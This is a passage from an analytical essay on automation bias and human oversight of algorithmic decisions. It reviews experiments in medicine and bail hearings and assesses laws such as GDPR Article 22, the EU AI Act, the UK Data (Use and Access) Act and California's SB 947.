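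An earlier experiment found much stronger deference. Dratsch and colleagues, as described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Experts in this experiment were therefore affected a good deal less than novices, whereas Solove and Matsumi quote a claim that overreliance "seems to afflict experts as much as novices".

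Even doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT advice with planted errors reasoned significantly worse than those given advice without them.

People may defer to algorithms less in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. A classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the physicians were not copying the chatbot, though it could also mean that they largely ignored it.

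### Judges and risk scores

The most relevant field experiment took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court officials holding first hearings after an arrest saw a risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, used a person's age, charge and criminal record to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The official could release the person on a signature or require cash bail.

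Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that the tool changed decisions modestly. Among people who scored five out of six for risk of new crime, 45 percent were released on a signature when the official saw the assessment, compared with 58 percent when the official did not. But the trial found no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. New crimes followed in 28 percent of cases with the assessment and 27 percent of those without.

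Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The tool was not good at separating risky people from safe ones, and cash bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If so, the score's limited accuracy and bail's small effect mattered more than how people used the score.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 of these cases to compare the judge, the tool and the two together. They counted it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have behaved if released on a signature, or to release someone who then misbehaved. Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature, but random assignment still made it possible to compare error rates. The share of people who would have behaved should be about the same in both halves, so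 it cancels out when they subtract one error rate from the other.

Seeing the recommendation did not significantly reduce the judge's mistakes. The judge's decisions agreed with it in 75.5 percent of cases where the judge had seen it and 69.9 percent of cases where the judge had not. Seeing it therefore raised the overall rate of agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, which suggests that most of the agreement was not deference.

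Following the tool every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. How much worse depends on how bad one thinks an unnecessary bail order is compared with a wrongful release. For violent crime, the data favored the judge even if an unnecessary order was only about a third as bad as a wrongful release. For missed court dates, the data favored the judge only if an unnecessary order was at least 1.63 times as bad, and below that it was unclear which was better. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no ratio between 0.01 and 100 that clearly favored the tool.

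This differs from the results for the bail algorithm that Sunstein praises, which appeared to beat judges by a wide margin in simulations. That algorithm used machine learning, while the Dane County tool adds up points for a few factors, so neither result applies to algorithms in general.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed other research on courts in *Man and Machine* and reached a similar conclusion, that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found that judges often override the tools, and saw no sign that judges use them as a shortcut. In Virginia, the influence of the state's sentencing tool declined over time. Automation bias therefore seems to be a weaker objection to risk scores in court than the essay implies. However, judges are used to deciding for themselves, and a caseworker who needs a supervisor's permission to disagree with a tool may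 behave quite differently.

Overriding the tool is sometimes the right decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make better use of details the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will misbehave.

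### What accuracy leaves out

Almost all of these studies measure accuracy by comparing decisions with a known outcome, such as whether a review was fake or a defendant was arrested again. Solove and Matsumi doubt that accuracy is the right standard for decisions about people, so it is unclear whether they can use this evidence at all.

Solove and Matsumi can use these experiments against people who promise more accurate decisions. If a court adopts a risk score to make better predictions and the predictions do not improve, the score has failed at its purpose, whatever else matters in sentencing. But judging by accuracy also favors removing the human wherever the machine is more accurate alone. According to Medical Economics, a 2026 JAMA article by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, including the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, makes a similar argument about medicine. When AI alone is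 consistently better, they write, adding people to correct it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". Solove and Matsumi would not accept this for sentencing, but they would have to appeal to values that the experiments did not measure.

Measuring accuracy also does not distinguish mercy from prejudice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges in Virginia gave some offenders lighter sentences than the sentencing tool recommended, for reasons connected with age, marital status and employment, and gave Black offenders longer ones. If the only question is who will reoffend, both kinds of departure may count as errors, even though a judge might have good reason to be lenient with a parent who has a steady job and has none to punish someone more for being Black.

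The added weight people give to risk is better evidence for the essay, because it can be measured without knowing which decision was correct. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight in simulated bail and sentencing decisions after seeing a risk assessment. This change is not necessarily for the worse, since they might have given risk too little weight before. But no legislature chose the new balance, and Green reports that people do not notice the shift. These experiments test the essay's thesis more directly than the larger literature on accuracy does, though they are few and the decisions were not real.

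A person may also be involved in a decision for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and being accountable for the result. A reviewer who never improved a prediction could still listen to a defendant and take responsibility for the sentence. Reviewers may not actually do this, and one who feels that the machine made the decision seems unlikely to do it well.

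## Laws that require human involvement, and how the essay was received

Legislators often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to take part in the decision. Solove and Matsumi discuss these requirements in the last part of their essay and give more warnings than instructions. They repeat that "a good blueprint is lacking" for hybrid decisions but don't provide one themselves.

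### What the essay asks of policymakers

Solove and Matsumi argue that before lawmakers require a person in an automated process, they should work out what that person will do, when, and how. They also want lawmakers to address bias in the data, the way numbers skew decisions, and the belief that AI is objective and thinks as people do. They expect this belief to be hard to change because some AI products are designed to encourage it.

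Their more useful advice is to look first at the decision itself. They think many attempts to combine people and machines fail because nobody has settled what the decision is for. In sentencing, someone has to define recidivism and decide how much it should count, and a risk tool distracts from both tasks. Their other example is a law school that uses an algorithm to find applicants who will pass the bar exam and get a lucrative job. The school may turn away people who would pass on a later attempt, who would do well with the right training, or who want to work in journalism or low-paid public interest law. A human reviewer might find all the algorithm's predictions correct, because the mistake, if it is one, is in the criteria the school chose.

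Solove and Matsumi say that the law's main goal should be to produce good decisions, or at least to prevent bad ones. They list sixteen qualities of good decision-making, including humility, empathy, due process, accuracy about facts and philosophical depth. No legislature could enact that list, since it has no order of priority and some qualities conflict. But they don't propose a single rule for all AI. They say that landing a plane calls for high accuracy, while other values also matter a great deal in admissions, credit scoring and sentencing. The list works better as a set of questions to ask about one kind of decision at a time.

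### Solove on Article 22 of the GDPR

Solove and Matsumi say little about particular statutes in the essay. Solove repeats parts of its argument and applies them to privacy law in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025), a much longer article in the Florida Law Review. He focuses his criticism there on Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the GDPR permits such decisions, the person can obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result.

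Article 22 does not apply if a person helps to make the decision, and it includes human intervention as part of the remedy if nobody does. Solove objects to both provisions. Many decisions are already hybrid, he argues, so the article doesn't cover them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing* and think the "vast majority" of AI deployments probably fall outside the "solely" category. Solove also repeats the essay's doubts about human reviewers as a remedy, and adds that the GDPR has no specific guidelines on how they should review a decision.

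He accepts that without the word "solely", Article 22 might cover any decision in which someone "just glanced at a statistic". But he finds the limit far too narrow, and suggests that a more plausible line "might be drawn where automation plays a material role".

He does not say how to tell when a role is material, and *Loomis* shows how hard that could be. If the COMPAS score made no difference to the sentence, as the trial judge said, it played no material role, and the protection would not apply in the best-known case of its kind. Lawmakers could instead ask whether the decision-maker received a score on a question that mattered to the decision. An outsider could check this without knowing what the decision-maker was thinking. But this test would cover a great many decisions, which is the problem that "solely" was meant to prevent.

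Solove also wants the law to regulate the quality of decisions as well as the procedure for making them. He regards the safeguards in *Loomis* as mostly cosmetic. He thinks transparency is also inadequate, because few people can follow a complex algorithm and checking its output may require personal data about millions of other people. A right to correct errors is of little use against a prediction. He concludes that the law's primary objective should be fair decisions. As one possible route, he cites Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas's idea that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat discriminatory AI as an unfair trade practice.

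Solove quotes an objection from the law professor Eric Goldman, who doesn't want privacy experts making policy outside their field because they "lack the requisite expertise". The objection is stronger against rules about quality than against rules about procedure. A data protection authority can check whether a bank offered a human review, but is less able to judge whether the bank should have made the loan. Solove replies that privacy law, if properly designed, would do much to solve AI's privacy problems. That may be so, but whether a dismissal or a prison sentence is fair seems to be a question for employment or criminal law.

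### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 14 applies even when a person makes the final decision, so it covers hybrid decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, explains that the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organization using the system, to choose overseers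 with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

This explicitly addresses automation bias, one of the essay's concerns, but requires only that overseers be aware of it. The experiment on the *Loomis* warnings suggests that an overseer could be well aware of the bias and still defer to the system.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a caseworker may defer to the system because she has two hundred files to clear, and the software company has no control over her workload. Article 26(2) could help her if regulators interpret "authority" and "support" broadly. Neither article covers what she should do when the system's rule conflicts with her own sense of the case, which Solove and Matsumi consider the deeper problem.

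The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a database. According to a copy of the text published by the data protection firm DATUREX, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two reviewers' errors would probably overlap, because they would be looking at the same pair of faces and the same suggestion from the machine. If each would wrongly confirm a false match one time in five, both would do so one time in 25 if their errors were independent, but more often if their errors overlapped. The requirement can also be waived for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match can do serious harm in those uses.

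None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

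### The United Kingdom

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed most solely automated decisions, provided the organization offers safeguards. The main exception is for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, which still need explicit consent or a specific legal basis. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* reports that the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles to innovation.

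Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision is based on profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but with Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

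If a significant decision about someone is solely automated, Article 22C requires the organization to tell them about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome.

The word "meaningful" partly addresses the essay's worry about rubber-stamping, because the rules still apply when an employee approves every output without looking. It is less clear whether they apply when a reviewer reads each file carefully but almost always agrees with the algorithm. Frequent agreement could be a sign of automation bias or of a good algorithm. The Dane County judge usually agreed with the risk tool even without seeing its recommendation.

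The UK rules don't address Solove's main complaint. A job applicant has all four safeguards under Article 22C if software alone rejects her, but none of them if a manager rejects her after giving the software's score too much weight, though other data protection rights still apply. This difference makes sense only if the manager's involvement already protects her, which the essay disputes.

The same Act has looser rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police can withhold all four safeguards where necessary, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may never learn of the decision, and so cannot correct the file or give their side. The public must rely entirely on the officer to spot the algorithm's mistakes, and the evidence that officers can do this is weak.

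For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. The rule therefore does not apply if an official could have intervened but never did. Of the tests discussed here, this one is the most open to the essay's criticism.

### California's SB 947

California's new law is narrower and more demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's federation of labor unions sponsored the bill and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

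The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion. Employers may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", they must have a person corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Employers may not use the output for the decision if they cannot corroborate it or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

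The employer must notify the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the system's output. The employee can also ask for a description of their data that the system used.

SB 947 comes closer to what Solove wants than the European rules on automated decisions do, because it regulates some hybrid decisions and gives the reviewer a specific task. It also addresses Solove and Matsumi's worry about the effort it takes to depart from an algorithm. Under SB 947, following the algorithm takes effort too, because the employer cannot use its output until someone has corroborated it.

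The law's weak point is the word "corroborate", because a manager who has to find support for a dismissal will probably find something in a thick personnel file. The law also allows the reviewer to use the same data as the system, so if a productivity tracker recorded someone's medical leave as idleness, the reviewer could confirm the score from the same faulty record. An earlier version was stricter. It required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to a June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature. In April, another analysis for the Legislature had described a bill that required review whenever a system assisted a decision, even if the employer did not primarily rely on the system.

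Employers may also dispute what "primarily" means. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, which discusses a similar bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, found no clear guidance on when relying "primarily" on a system becomes relying "solely" on it. The boundary between primary and lesser reliance seems just as unclear. SB 947 partly deals with this by putting the burden of proof on the employer. Once someone shows that a system was used, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. This is a practical answer to the difficulty with Solove's "material role", because the employer knows how it reached the decision.

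The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and they know more about dismissals than a privacy regulator would. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which a large employer may hardly notice, though courts can also award damages. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The law does not cover hiring, where the evidence about many firms sharing one algorithm is strongest.

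On the same day, Newsom signed a related law that restricts the use of AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions. The law addresses a concern in the essay that is separate from accuracy. Solove and Matsumi cite Karen Levy's research on truck drivers, whose employers use AI to monitor them constantly to correct human "weakness". They argue that such a system can seriously harm drivers even if it improves their driving.

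### Reasons for human review other than accuracy

So far these laws have been judged by whether a reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. Supporters of the laws can fairly reply that people have other reasons to want a human involved.

One reason to require human involvement is dignity. Solove cites Meg Leta Jones, who explains that the GDPR is based on the view that wholly automated treatment dehumanizes people, because "a machine can only treat a human in a computational manner". On this view, a bank that rightly refuses someone a loan may still owe them a conversation with a person who can understand what the refusal means. Chatbots can now respond politely to complaints, so the argument has to rest on the respondent being human rather than on the quality of the response.

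Another is the chance to contest a decision. Most of the experiments on oversight tested people who reviewed cases routinely. A reviewer who hears a complaint also learns what the affected person has to say, which may not be in the file. Reviewing only contested cases also limits the harm a poor reviewer can do. If a system makes 10,000 decisions and 300 people complain, even a reviewer much worse than the machine can spoil only 300 of them. But people who don't know their rights, or have no time to use them, don't benefit. The value of contesting decisions is a good argument for the review that the GDPR and the UK rules offer on request, and a weaker one for having a person review every output.

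The third reason, accountability, is less clear-cut. A named official can be questioned, overruled or dismissed, but Wilson and colleagues quote Green's warning that oversight policies allow agencies "to shirk accountability for any harms that result". A reviewer with two minutes per case may take the blame for software that somebody else chose. Accountability therefore also requires the people who bought the system to answer for it.

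A reviewer provides these benefits only by reviewing the case. A nominal reviewer may make things worse, because the person affected will believe somebody considered their case. California's notice could have this effect if the corroboration behind it was cursory.

Solove and Matsumi have no reason to reject any of this, since they list empathy, due process and listening to the people affected as good qualities. Their evidence of deference and ignored warnings mainly weakens the claim that human review makes decisions more accurate.

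### Responses to the essay

In an article of his own, Solove used the essay's argument in a broader account of privacy law. In May 2026, Wilson and colleagues at Swansea and Bristol universities quoted the essay's abstract as an example of how writers have been "emphatic" about the difficulty of combining people and machines.

Wilson and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to control engineering, where a sensor sends information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back, and a person can be part of the circuit. A system that scores loan applicants usually has no such circuit, because it doesn't routinely send its decisions back to the source of its data. The phrase also blurs the difference between being kept informed and being in control. Wilson and colleagues say this lets companies and commentators make a system sound safe without explaining what the person does,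 a practice they call "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They think the law has sometimes encouraged it. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did.

Wilson and colleagues are more hopeful than Solove and Matsumi. They see "prospects for leveraging the complementary strengths" of people and machines if designers pay attention to who is involved, what those people can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in has any effect. This hardly rebuts Solove and Matsumi, who also allow that the right mix may exist and ask for the same kind of study. Wilson and colleagues don't offer a tested design that would count as the missing blueprint. They propose to survey and observe people whose job is to check AI decisions, and to find out how often they override them.
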